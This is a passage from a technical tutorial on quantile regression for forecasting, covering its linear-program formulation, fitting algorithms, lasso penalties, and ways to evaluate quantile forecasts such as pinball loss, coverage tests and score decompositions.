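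The fitted function can also have flat stretches. Suppose an underlying variable has the quantile $x'\beta(\tau)$, but the recorded outcome, like rainfall, is never below zero. The quantile of the recorded outcome is then $\max(0,x'\beta(\tau))$. In 1986, the econometrician James Powell proposed fitting this function directly. This gives consistent estimates, but the search can end in a local minimum that isn't the best fit. A simpler method is to fit a line and replace negative forecasts with zero. Because outcomes can't be negative, the replacement never increases the pinball loss, but it doesn't correct any distortion the floor at zero caused in the fitted line.

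The 0.9 quantile of a day's total demand is generally not the sum of the 24 hourly 0.9 quantiles. Two independent standard normal errors each have a 0.9 quantile of 1.28, but their sum has a 0.9 quantile of 1.81, not 2.56. The quantiles add up only when the parts always rise and fall together. A forecaster who needs a quantile of net load should therefore model net load directly, or model how the errors in demand, wind and solar vary together.

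### Predictors, windows and levels

In time series, the most useful predictor is often the outcome's own recent past. Koenker and Xiao (2006), in *Quantile autoregression*, study the model

$$Q_\tau(Y_t\mid\text{past})=\theta_0(\tau)+\theta_1(\tau)\,Y_{t-1}+\dots+\theta_m(\tau)\,Y_{t-m},$$

in which the weights on past values may differ by level. In a classical autoregression those weights are constant, and the past can only shift the distribution of the next value. Here it can also change the spread and shape.

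They applied it to 699 weekly observations of the American retail price of petrol, from August 1990 to February 2004. The sum of the weights on past prices, which measures how much of a price level carries over into the following week, rises steadily from 0.948 at τ = 0.1 to 1.047 at τ = 0.9. So if last week's price was 10 cents higher and the recent weekly changes were the same, this week's 0.1 quantile is about 9.5 cents higher and the 0.9 quantile about 10.5 cents higher. Their test rejected the same weights at all quantile levels, with a statistic of 8.35 against a 5% critical value of 5.56. They read the result as asymmetric dynamics, in which prices fall back after weak weeks but show no such tendency after strong ones. Errors that grow in proportion to the price would also spread the quantiles in this way, and fitting the model to the logarithm of the price would help distinguish the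 two explanations.

A series can be stable even when some of its weights exceed 1. It would grow without limit if it were multiplied by 1.047 every week, but the large weights apply only in weeks when the outcome lands high in its distribution. For a model with one lag, Koenker and Xiao show that the series is stable in the long run if the squared weight averages less than 1 over all levels and the errors are well behaved. In one of their simulations, the weight is 0.85 + 0.25τ, which reaches 1.10 at the highest level. Its average square is 0.956, so the series keeps returning to its usual range.

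Lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, so Koenker and Xiao regard the linear form as a local approximation, valid over the range of past values that matters. They chose the number of lags with the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of coefficients. Comparing the pinball loss on later data instead would match the forecasting task more closely.

The model can use only lags whose values are known when the forecast is due. A forecast two days ahead can use yesterday's outcome but not tomorrow's, so its shortest usable lag is longer than for a forecast one day ahead. One solution is to fit a separate regression for each horizon. The other is to simulate by drawing a uniform number, computing the next value from the coefficients at that quantile level, feeding that value back in, and repeating many times. Simulation needs the coefficients at all levels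 and a model that is right at each of them, while the separate regressions need only the level of interest.

Similarly, a model that will run on forecasts of an outside predictor, such as wind output, should be trained on past forecasts of it. Training on the actual wind output would leave the errors of the wind forecast out of the residuals, and the quantiles would come out too close together.

Calendar effects enter as yes-or-no variables, like the baker's Saturday. With an intercept in the model, seven days of the week need only six such variables, because a seventh would be redundant and leave the coefficients undetermined. A yearly cycle takes two predictors, a sine and a cosine of the date. For hours of the day, one can fit either a single model with hourly intercepts or 24 separate models. The single model gives a predictor such as temperature the same effect at 3 a.m. as at 6 p.m.,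 while each separate model is fitted to only a twenty-fourth of the data.

Choosing how far back the training data should reach also involves a compromise. Old data may describe a market or a power system that no longer exists, but a short window leaves few observations in the tails. With ninety daily observations and τ = 0.975, only about two outcomes lie above the line, far too few to estimate several coefficients. *Fast algorithms for the quantile regression process* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly, 2019) repeats a rule of thumb that, with continuous predictors, the usual normal approximation to the estimates is satisfactory if the level is at least $15p/n$ away from both 0 and 1, where $p$ is the number of coefficients and $n$ the number of observations. With ten coefficients and τ = 0.975, this requires 6,000 observations. The rule concerns confidence intervals for the coefficients,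 and a forecast may still be useful with fewer observations, but it gives a rough idea of how much data high levels need.

The intended use determines which quantile levels to fit. A single decision with known costs needs one level, as in the newsvendor rule. A 95% interval needs two, and a picture of the whole distribution may need 99, one for each percentile. Each level is fitted separately, so adding one does not change the other fits.

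### The linear program

Fitting the model at level τ means finding the coefficients $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_\tau(y_i-x_i'b).$$

Calculus is awkward here, because the loss has a corner wherever the line touches a point. The standard solution is to split each residual into a positive part $u_i$, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the line, and a negative part $v_i$, the amount by which it falls short. The problem becomes

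$$\min_{b,u,v}\;\tau\sum_i u_i+(1-\tau)\sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i'b+u_i-v_i=y_i,\;\;u_i\ge0,\;\;v_i\ge0.$$

The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. In an optimal solution, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are never both positive, although the constraints allow it. If they were, reducing both by the same small amount would still satisfy the constraints and would lower the objective by τ + (1 − τ) = 1 per unit.

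At least one optimal line passes through $p$ or more of the points, provided that no predictor is a linear combination of the others. An optimal line that passes through fewer than $p$ points can move while still passing through them, just as a line through a single point can rotate about it. Until it meets another point, no point changes sides, so the total loss changes at a constant rate. That rate must be zero, since otherwise moving the line in one of the two directions would reduce the loss. The line can therefore move without changing the loss until it meets another point, and the argument repeats until it passes through $p$ of them. When the intercept is the only coefficient, this means that one of the observations is always a sample quantile.

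The intercept fixes how many points lie below the line. Let $N$ be the number strictly below, and suppose that exactly $p$ points lie on the line. By the same count as for a single forecast, raising the whole line by a small $h$ changes the loss by $(N+p-n\tau)h$, and lowering it changes the loss by $(n\tau-N)h$. At the optimum neither can be negative, so

$$\frac{N}{n}\le\tau\le\frac{N+p}{n}.$$

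Koenker obtains the same bounds for points in general position, meaning that no more than $p$ of them lie on any one line (or plane, with more predictors). With 100 observations, ten coefficients and τ = 0.9, between 80 and 90 outcomes will fall strictly below the fitted plane, however poorly the model describes the data. Coverage on the training data therefore can't be used to judge the model, because it will be close to the stated level either way.

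### Four points

Suppose we fit a line to the points (0, 1), (1, 4), (2, 3) and (3, 9) with τ = 0.75. A line has two coefficients, so some optimal line passes through two of the points, and we only need to check the six lines through pairs of points.

| Line through | Equation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (3, 9) | 1.5 + 2.5$x$ | 1.000 |
| (0, 1) and (3, 9) | 1 + 2.667$x$ | 1.083 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 4) | 1 + 3$x$ | 1.250 |
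| (0, 1) and (2, 3) | 1 + $x$ | 5.250 |
| (1, 4) and (2, 3) | 5 − $x$ | 6.250 |
| (2, 3) and (3, 9) | −9 + 6$x$ | 12.750 |

The two remaining points lie 0.5 and 3.5 below the best line, so the loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Two of the four points are strictly below the line and the other two are on it, so the bounds hold: 2/4 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 4/4. Least squares gives 0.8 + 2.3$x$, which has a pinball loss of 2.4 at this level.

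Because of locality, moving the point (2, 3) down to (2, −100) doesn't change the quantile line. But if the point moves sideways to (20, 3), the best quantile line passes through (20, 3) and (3, 9) and slopes downwards. As Chernozhukov and colleagues note, quantile regression resists outliers in the outcome but not in the predictors.

### Algorithms and their speed

Checking every candidate is impractical on real data, since 1,000 observations and five coefficients give about 8 trillion sets of five points. The simplex method visits only a few of them. It starts from one candidate and exchanges one of the points on the line for another whenever this lowers the loss. In the example, starting from the line through (0, 1) and (1, 4), the method moves first to the line through (0, 1) and (3, 9), with a loss of 1.083, and then to the optimum. No exchange lowers the loss further, and because the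 total loss is convex (bowl-shaped, though with flat facets), a candidate with no downhill direction is a global minimum.

Ian Barrodale and Frank Roberts published an algorithm for median regression in 1974, which later authors extended to other quantiles. Its computing time grows roughly with the square of the number of observations. SAS's *The QUANTREG Procedure*, the manual for a widely used commercial program, recommends the algorithm for data sets with fewer than 5,000 observations and fewer than 50 variables.

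Interior-point methods move through the interior of the feasible region and approach a corner only at the end. They replace each constraint with a penalty that grows steeply near the boundary, then relax the penalty step by step as they approach the solution. For quantile regression, each step solves a weighted least-squares problem. According to Chernozhukov and colleagues, the number of operations is of order $np^3\log^2 n$, which grows almost in proportion to the number of observations but steeply with the number of coefficients.

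Stephen Portnoy and Koenker added a shortcut in 1997 that uses the insensitivity shown in the outlier example. If certain points are known to lie above the optimal line, their exact heights don't matter, and a single artificial point can replace them all. The procedure first fits a subsample of about $(pn)^{2/3}$ observations, which is about 46,000 for a million observations and ten coefficients. It uses this fit to guess which points are far above or far below the line for the full dataset. It then merges each of these groups into one point, solves the smaller problem, and checks the guesses. If any were wrong, it corrects them and solves again. The answer is exact once no wrong guesses remain.

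Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the idea across quantile levels, because the line at τ = 0.50 is a good guide to which points lie above and below the line at τ = 0.51. They also propose a faster approximation that takes one correction step from each level to the next. In their application, fitting 91 quantile levels to 2,194,021 observations, with 100 repetitions on resampled data to measure precision, took about 30 minutes on a laptop. They estimated that Stata's built-in commands would take over two months. Part of the difference is due to the old simplex code those commands used.

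A newer approach changes the loss instead of the algorithm. Fernandes, Guerre and Horta (2019), in *Smoothing quantile regressions*, replace the pinball loss at each residual by its average over a small window around that residual. With equal weights over a window from $-h$ to $h$, the result is

$$\ell_h(u)=\big(\tau-\tfrac12\big)u+\frac{u^2}{4h}+\frac h4\quad\text{for }|u|\le h,$$

and the ordinary pinball loss for larger residuals. A small parabola has taken the place of the corner. The smoothed loss is still convex, which an earlier method by Joel Horowitz did not achieve, and it has a slope everywhere, so a program can simply walk downhill. He, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference*, built such a program, called conquer.

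Koenker tested it against his own interior-point code and reported the results in a blog post, *Computational Breakthroughs for Quantile Regression* (2020). These are some of his average times on simulated normal data:

| Observations | Predictors | Interior point (seconds) | Smoothed loss (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.292 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.531 | 0.063 |
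| 100,000 | 200 | 21.391 | 0.967 |

The smoothed estimates were also slightly closer to the truth, with an average error of 0.594 against 0.616 in the largest case. Koenker's explanation is that smoothing in effect averages several neighbouring quantiles, which reduces noise. Smoothing also introduces a bias, of order $h^2$ in the analysis by He and colleagues, so the window has to shrink as the sample grows. Normal data with no outliers are an easy test of this trade-off. Where outcomes are sparse or the density changes quickly, as in the tails, a window of the same width mixes quantiles that differ more. The smoothed line also need not pass through any data points, so the bounds on $N$ hold only approximately.

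Memory can be a tighter limit than time. In an example from He and colleagues, the data on monthly returns of American shares include about 2 million training observations and 920 predictors. The predictors alone take up about 15 gigabytes at standard precision, and the researchers warn that the interior-point solver in R may run out of memory or take too long on a personal computer.

Stochastic subgradient descent needs almost no memory, because it reads one observation at a time. After each it updates the coefficients by

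$$b\leftarrow b+\eta\,x_i\,\big(\tau-\mathbf 1\{y_i<x_i'b\}\big),$$

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. At τ = 0.9, an outcome above the forecast raises the intercept by 0.9η and one below lowers it by 0.1η. Wei and colleagues found a single pass of this kind more than 100 times faster than conquer and the Python package statsmodels on large simulated data sets.

The answer is only approximate, because with a constant learning rate the coefficients keep fluctuating around a point that can differ from the correct one. Wei and colleagues show that averaging over the entire run does not remove this bias fast enough for valid confidence intervals. To correct this, they discard the early part of the run and use a smaller learning rate for longer data sets. Their simulated predictors were also all on the same scale. If some predictors are in megawatts and others in percentages,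 a single learning rate will be too large for some coefficients and too small for others unless the user rescales the predictors first.

General-purpose solvers can also fit the model, since the problem is an ordinary linear program. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) describes solvers that run many steps on graphics processors, each needing little computation, and that are now competitive with commercial software on large linear programs. That comparison is not specific to quantile regression, so it doesn't show that these solvers would outperform the specialised methods.

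For most forecasting work, the choice of fitting method hardly matters. Suppose a utility refits 99 quantile levels for each of 24 hours every day, with 5,000 observations and 50 predictors. By Koenker's timings, the 2,376 fits would take about 12 minutes with the interior-point method and 38 seconds with the smoothed loss. The interior-point method is exact and is the sensible default at this size. The faster methods are more useful for very large data sets or many repeated fits.

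Koenker maintains the R package quantreg, which includes simplex and interior-point methods. Its manual, *Package 'quantreg'*, also lists nonlinear, penalised and censored models. On his software page, he offers a Matlab version of the interior-point code and describes the SAS procedure as closely modelled on his package. The smoothed method is available in the R package conquer.

### Penalties for many predictors

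With many predictors, the coefficients with the smallest loss on the training data often follow its noise. A penalty on large coefficients counteracts this. The lasso minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_\tau(y_i-x_i'b)+\lambda\sum_{j\ge1}|b_j|,$$

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength and the sum leaves out the intercept. The absolute values split into positive and negative parts just as the residuals did, so the problem is still a linear program, which Koenker considers a particular convenience. Ridge regression penalises $b_j^2$ instead and leads to a quadratic program. The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so selects predictors, while ridge shrinks them all and tends to share the weight among predictors that move together.

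On the four points, a lasso penalty leaves the slope at 2.5 until λ reaches 1.5, and beyond that the best slope is zero. The slope jumps because the loss, minimised over the intercept, falls at a constant rate of 1.5 per unit of slope between 0 and 2.5. The lasso penalty adds λ per unit of slope, so it outweighs that fall only when λ exceeds 1.5. A ridge penalty leaves the slope at 2.5 up to λ = 0.3 and then reduces it gradually, to 1.5 at λ = 0.5 and to 0.5 at λ = 1.5. With more data, the lasso's jumps become smaller and more numerous.

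Leaving the intercept out of the penalty matters more here than in least squares. The argument about raising and lowering the whole line involves only the intercept, so it still holds when the slopes are penalised, and about a share τ of the training outcomes still lies below the fit. Penalising the intercept would pull every forecast towards zero, and the share below the fit would no longer be about τ. The penalty also depends on the predictors' units, since a temperature has a smaller coefficient in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. The usual precaution is to rescale all predictors to the same spread before fitting.

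Fast lasso programs for least squares change one coefficient at a time. With the pinball loss, this can stop short of the minimum, as the second-best line in the table shows. At 1 + 2.667$x$, where the loss is 1.083, changing only the intercept or only the slope cannot lower the loss, but changing both together can reach the optimum. Kim and Basu (2025), in *A Pathwise Coordinate Descent Algorithm for LASSO Penalized Quantile Regression*, found that their one-at-a-time method tended to get stuck when they lowered λ in small steps, so they add a little random noise to the coefficients between steps. In simulations with 300 observations and up to 1,000 predictors, the method ran faster than the interior-point method as the number of predictors grew, with similar accuracy. They do not prove that it always reaches the minimum, so it is worth comparing a few of its solutions with those of a linear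 program.

For choosing the strength λ, Kim and Basu mention information criteria and cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and measures the loss on the rest. Koenker saw no consensus on the choice in 2017. He had earlier recommended an information criterion that measures a model's complexity by the number of points the fit passes through, but he found very attractive a proposal by Alexandre Belloni and Victor Chernozhukov that derives λ from the random variation of the loss's slope at the true coefficients. Forecasters can choose λ separately for each quantile level, using the pinball loss on a later stretch of data. The selected predictors may then differ between the median and the 0.95 quantile. This can reflect real differences in what drives the tail, but with few outcomes above the 0.95 line, it can just as easily be noise.

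## Checking quantile forecasts on new data

A fitted quantile line leaves about the right share of its training outcomes below it no matter how poor the model is, so checking it requires outcomes that were not used to fit it. For the baker, making 26 loaves on weekdays and 42 on Saturdays would have cost 94 over the ten days, 43% less than the best fixed number, but those numbers came from the same ten days. If we instead leave out one day at a time and forecast it with the 0.75 quantiles of the other nine, the two-number plan costs 154 and the fixed number 202, so the saving falls to 24%. Nearly all of the increase in the two-number plan's cost comes from Saturdays, where each forecast uses only the three other Saturdays.

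### Forecasting from the past only

Leaving out single days is too lenient a test for data ordered in time, because the model can still learn from days after the one it forecasts. Rolling-origin evaluation avoids this by fitting the model only to the data available on a first forecast date, then forecasting the next period and storing the forecasts. The date then moves forward, the model is refitted, and the process repeats. The training window can either expand or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest data at each step.

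Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2023), in *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*, used fixed-length windows to forecast five-minute prices in South Australia. Every midnight from January 2018 to December 2021, they refitted their models and forecast the next 24 hours, then shifted all the windows by a day. They combined several models using weights based on the 35 days before each forecast. Like the coefficients, these weights must be chosen without using the data on which the forecasts are tested. The same applies to anything else the forecaster chooses by looking at data, such as the predictors, the transformation or the strength of a penalty.

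The alternative is to settle such choices before the test period begins. Browell and Fasiolo (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, did this for 14 regions of Great Britain. They developed their models by cross-validation on 2014–2017, then tested them on 2018, refitting every two weeks on an expanding window. The average pinball loss of a standard benchmark model rose from 0.083 in cross-validation to 0.092 in the test. That rise could mean only that 2018 was a harder year to forecast. But the benchmark's coverage, nearly perfect in cross-validation, was also clearly wrong in about half the regions in the test, so the cross-validation results had been too favourable.

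### The loss at each level

The first number to compute from the stored forecasts is the mean pinball loss at each quantile level,

$$\bar L_\tau=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\rho_\tau(y_t-q_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the forecast for period $t$. The expected pinball loss is lowest at a τ quantile, and Gneiting calls a score with this kind of property consistent: under any distribution, no forecast has a lower expected score than the requested quantity. If every other forecast does worse, the score is strictly consistent. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, spells out the incentive: if lower scores earn higher rewards, forecasters do best by reporting the requested quantity of their own distribution.

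As in Gneiting's simulation, a forecast can score better than the correct one if the scoring function is unsuitable. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and the task is to forecast its 0.9 quantile, 1.28. The expected absolute error is 1.38 for the correct answer but 0.80 for a forecast of zero, the median. The expected pinball loss at τ = 0.9 is lower for the correct answer, at 0.18, than for zero, at 0.40. Percentage error, which Gneiting found to be very common in business, is also unsuitable, because for a positive outcome the forecast that minimises its expected value tends to lie below even the median.

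The size of the loss means little by itself. For a normal outcome with standard deviation σ, the expected loss of a perfect forecast is σ times the standard normal density at its τ-quantile. With σ = 1, this is 0.399 at the median, 0.175 at τ = 0.9 and 0.027 at τ = 0.99, so a smaller loss at a higher level does not mean the forecast is better. The loss also grows with the scale of the data. Changing megawatts to kilowatts multiplies every loss by a thousand, and a large region will dominate an average over regions unless the forecaster rescales the data first, as Browell and Fasiolo did.

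It is easier to interpret the percentage gain over a benchmark,

$$100\left(1-\frac{\bar L_\tau}{\bar L_\tau^{\text{bench}}}\right)\%,$$

computed on the same periods. A sensible benchmark is the τ quantile of recent outcomes for the same hour or kind of day, also recomputed from past data at each step. The gain depends heavily on this choice, since a benchmark that ignores an obvious daily cycle makes almost any model look good.

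### Averages over levels

A forecaster who issues many quantiles may want a single score for all of them. The usual choice for a full forecast distribution $F$ is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau(y-q_\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The second equality makes it an average of doubled pinball losses. To see why it holds, take the levels whose quantile lies above the outcome. Their loss is $(1-\tau)(q_\tau-y)$, which is $1-\tau$ integrated over all $x$ from $y$ to $q_\tau$. A point $x$ lies below $q_\tau$ exactly when $F(x)<\tau$. Integrating over the levels first therefore gives

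$$\int_y^\infty\int_{F(x)}^1(1-\tau)\,d\tau\,dx=\tfrac12\int_y^\infty(1-F(x))^2dx .$$

The levels whose quantile lies below the outcome give $\tfrac12\int_{-\infty}^yF(x)^2dx$ in the same way, and doubling the sum gives the CRPS. The factor of two also makes the score at the median equal to the absolute error. *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19* (2020) includes this factor in its definition of the quantile score, so published losses can differ by a factor of two simply because their definitions differ.

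In practice there are only finitely many quantiles. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American forecasting teams submitted a median and 11 prediction intervals for deaths and hospital admissions. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe how to score them. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated coverage $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

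$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha(l-y)^++\frac2\alpha(y-u)^+ ,$$

the width plus a penalty for a miss. It equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses of the two endpoints. The weighted interval score combines $K$ intervals with the median $m$:

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

With these weights, the WIS is the plain average of the doubled pinball losses over all $2K+1$ quantiles. For example, if a forecast has a median of 28 and an 80% interval from 20 to 40, and the outcome is 46, the interval score is 20 + 10 × 6 = 80 and the WIS is (9 + 8)/1.5 = 11.3. The doubled pinball losses at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 5.2, 18 and 10.8, which also average 11.3. Epidemiologists still use the pandemic's set of levels and weights, for example in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks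 and mechanistic models* (2026).

Averages of this kind give the far tails very little weight. For a correct normal forecast, the levels above 0.95 make up 5% of all levels but contribute only 1% of the expected CRPS. The levels above 0.99 contribute 0.05%, so doubling the loss at all of them would hardly change the total. A grid operator who buys reserves at the 97.5th percentile could easily pick the wrong model by comparing CRPS. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) links each quantile score to a ratio of costs, as the newsvendor rule does, so a forecaster who knows the costs should score the level they imply. If several levels matter, their scores can be combined with any non-negative weights, and the forecaster still cannot gain by misreporting.

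### Counting exceedances

About 10% of new outcomes should exceed a 0.9 quantile forecast. A forecast can have a lower loss than a benchmark and still fail this check, so we also count exceedances, the outcomes above the forecast, and compare their share with 1 − τ. Repeating this for many levels and plotting observed against stated coverage gives a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated model stays close to the diagonal.

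Suppose 17 of 100 outcomes exceed their 0.9 quantile forecasts, where we expect 10. Chance alone will produce some departure from 10. Paul Kupiec's 1995 test compares how probable the record is under the stated exceedance rate $p=1-\tau$ and under the observed rate $x/n$. Its statistic is

$$\text{LR}=2\left[x\ln\frac{x/n}{p}+(n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{1-p}\right].$$

Here the statistic equals 2 × (17 ln 1.7 + 83 ln 0.922) = 2 × (9.02 − 6.72) = 4.60. If the true rate is 10% and the exceedances are independent, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. We therefore reject the claim of 90% coverage at the 5% level (the p-value is about 0.03).

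Passing the test is weak evidence on samples of this size. Any count from 5 to 16 passes, which corresponds to observed coverage from 84% to 95%. A model whose true coverage is 85% would fail only about a third of the time. The test is even weaker at extreme quantile levels. With 100 forecasts of the 0.99 quantile, even zero exceedances give a statistic of only 2.01, and at least 192 forecasts are needed before the test can reject them for being too high.

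Coverage also can't rank forecasters. At τ = 0.9, someone who issues an absurdly high number on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth will have 90% coverage, even though the forecasts contain no information about the outcomes. Their pinball loss will be large because the forecasts are so far from the outcomes.

### Coverage within groups and over time

Correct overall coverage can hide large local errors, as it did on the baker's Saturdays. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 daytime and 100 night-time forecasts of the 0.9 quantile, with 18 exceedances by day and 2 by night. Overall, exactly 10% of outcomes exceed their forecasts, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. Calculated separately, the statistic is 5.9 for the daytime forecasts and 10.3 for the night-time forecasts, so both groups fail the test.

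Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, discuss a forecaster whose coverage errors cancel at every quantile level. The outcome is normal with a known mean and a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster mixes this correct distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted up or down according to a coin toss. With a shift of 1.5, the 0.9 quantile forecast has a true coverage of 99.1% when the copy is shifted up and 80.9% when it is shifted down. The average is 90%, so counting exceedances over the whole record will not reveal the problem, however long the record is.

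The remedy is to repeat the check within groups of similar cases. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) mentions grouping by period, region or interval length. For a linear model, grouping by ranges of each important predictor is especially informative, because even the best line can have the wrong coverage in part of a predictor's range. For an interval, outcomes above and below it need separate counts, because too many above can offset too few below.

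The groups must depend only on information available when the forecast was made. If we look only at days when prices turned out to be high, we'll find too many exceedances even for a perfect forecast. Also, with 24 hourly groups tested at the 5% level, on average about one will fail by chance, so a single failure is weak evidence against the forecast unless the same hour fails again in another period.

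Exceedances can also cluster in time. A reserve that fails on ten days in a row poses a different risk from one that fails on ten scattered days a year, but Kupiec's test gives the same result for both because it uses only the total. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test adds a comparison of the exceedance rate on days after an exceedance with the rate on other days. Suppose that 40 of 400 pairs of consecutive days begin with an exceedance. Of those 40, 12 also end with one, as do 28 of the other 360. The total rate is 40 in 400, which matches the 10% expected at τ = 0.9. But the rate is 30% after an exceedance and 7.8% on other days, and the likelihood-ratio statistic for the difference is 14.4, above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

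*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) evaluates 3,617 daily forecasts for futures on the S&P 500 share index, from 2008 to 2021. One method, historical simulation, takes the quantile of the last 250 days' returns. At τ = 0.05, returns fell below its forecast on 5.2% of days, and Kupiec's test gave a p-value of 0.70. The test that also checks for clustering gave 0.006. Because the forecast uses a full year of trading data, it reacts slowly when a crisis starts, and large losses then breach it repeatedly.

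Exceedances can cluster even when the forecasts are as good as they could be. If a forecaster issues all 24 hourly forecasts at midnight, a surprise cold front can push up demand for the whole afternoon, so exceedances at 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. will tend to coincide. Comparing the same hour on successive days avoids most of this clustering, provided that yesterday's outcome was known when today's forecast was made. The dependence between hours also makes Kupiec's test reject too often on pooled hourly data. Browell and Fasiolo widened the tolerance bands on their calibration plots to allow for this dependence.

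A more general check subtracts 1 − τ from the exceedance indicator and regresses the result on variables known in advance, such as yesterday's exceedance, the temperature or the forecast itself. If coverage is right at every value of those variables, all the true coefficients are zero.

### Comparing two forecasters

A model may have the lower average loss because of a few lucky days. The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, works on the loss differences $d_t=\rho_\tau(y_t-q_{1t})-\rho_\tau(y_t-q_{2t})$. Its statistic is

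$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\hat V$ estimates the variance of the differences, including the covariances between nearby days. In large samples, values outside ±1.96 indicate a real difference in expected loss at the 5% level.

The covariances can change whether the difference is significant. Suppose the average difference over 365 days is 0.8 and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 6. Treating the days as independent gives a statistic of 2.55. If the correlation is 0.3 between consecutive days and decays geometrically as the gap between days grows, the variance of the average is 1.86 times as large, and the statistic drops to 1.87 and is no longer significant.

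Browell and Fasiolo used the test to judge whether detailed weather maps improved their forecasts. On the 2018 data, the maps significantly improved the forecasts in two regions, significantly worsened them in three and made no significant difference in nine. Reporting only the two improved regions would have been misleading, because the difference over all regions was 0.6% and not significant. Cross-validation had suggested a small gain instead.

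Bracher and colleagues point out that the test has no widely accepted extension to handle dependence between forecasts for different places and horizons. One workable approach is to average each day's losses over all places and hours, then test the series of daily averages. This shows only whether one method is better overall. Long horizons usually have the largest and most variable losses and can dominate the average, so they are worth examining separately.

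At extreme levels, even a single series may be too short. Browell and Fasiolo consider the pinball loss of an individual tail quantile too variable to discriminate between forecasting systems. Suppose outcomes are independent and standard normal, one forecaster issues the true quantile, and a rival's forecast is always 0.3 too low. At the median, about 250 forecasts give an even chance of finding a significant difference. At τ = 0.99 it takes nearly 2,000, even though the rival's true coverage is only 97.9% and outcomes exceed the rival's forecast about twice as often as they should. The test depends almost entirely on the few days when the outcome comes near the forecast or exceeds it. With one year of daily data, a ranking at the 0.99 level is mostly due to chance. Comparing losses at less extreme levels and checking tail coverage separately is more informative, though agreement at 0.9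 does not guarantee agreement at 0.99.

### Separating calibration from information

Loss and coverage can disagree about which model is best. Lee (2026), in *A Markov duration model with power-law decay via level—slope matching*, found that density scores, quantile losses and tail exceedance rates favoured different models of the time between price changes. A decomposition of the loss can explain such conflicts. It has the form

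$$\text{mean loss}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Dimitriadis and Puke compute the three terms with two extra fits on the test data. The first is a linear quantile regression of the outcomes on the forecasts, which gives the best linear correction in hindsight. Miscalibration is how much this correction reduces the loss. The second fit is the best constant forecast, which is the sample quantile of the outcomes. Its loss is the uncertainty term, which is the same for every forecaster. Discrimination is the loss of the constant minus the loss of the corrected forecasts, so it measures how well the forecasts separate days with high quantiles from days with low ones. Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, because the original forecasts and the constant are both among the linear corrections the regression chooses from, so the best correction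 has a loss no higher than either.

These are their results for the 1% quantile of daily returns on the S&P futures, where the uncertainty term is 5.579:

| Forecast | Returns below it | Kupiec p-value | Mean loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of last 250 days | 1.3% | 0.137 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |
| Volatility model, daily returns | 1.8% | 0.001 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
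| Volatility model, five-minute returns | 2.3% | below 0.001 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |

The 250-day method is the only one that passes Kupiec's test, but it has by far the highest loss, and the difference from each of the other two is significant under the Diebold–Mariano test. It is well calibrated largely because its forecasts are nearly constant, which makes them easy to calibrate. The model using five-minute returns distinguishes calm days from dangerous ones much better, but returns fall below its forecasts 2.3% of the time, more than twice as often as they should. Dimitriadis and Puke conclude that banking rules based on counting exceedances can favour the less useful forecast. A bank should still correct the five-minute model's calibration before relying on it, but that is easier than making the 250-day method better at telling calm days from dangerous ones. With the best linear correction,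 the five-minute model's loss would be 3.748, while the 250-day method's would still be 5.036.

This correction uses the outcomes under evaluation, so it can diagnose a forecast's errors but could not have been issued as a forecast itself. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) makes the same distinction for isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that assumes only that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes. Gneiting and Resin plot this corrected value against the original forecast. If the curve lies below the diagonal on the right, the highest forecasts are too high. The isotonic curve can reveal bends that a line misses, and it avoids the arbitrary bins of older methods. But it can also follow noise, which exaggerates miscalibration in small samples. This is one reason Dimitriadis and Puke prefer a line. Allen and colleagues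 extend the isotonic version to prediction intervals.

Dimitriadis and Puke also provide tests of whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or discrimination. In their simulations with 500 forecasts, these tests detected differences more often than the Diebold–Mariano test when the forecasters differed in only one of the two. The tests still lost power at more extreme quantile levels.

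## What a straight line does when the true quantile is curved

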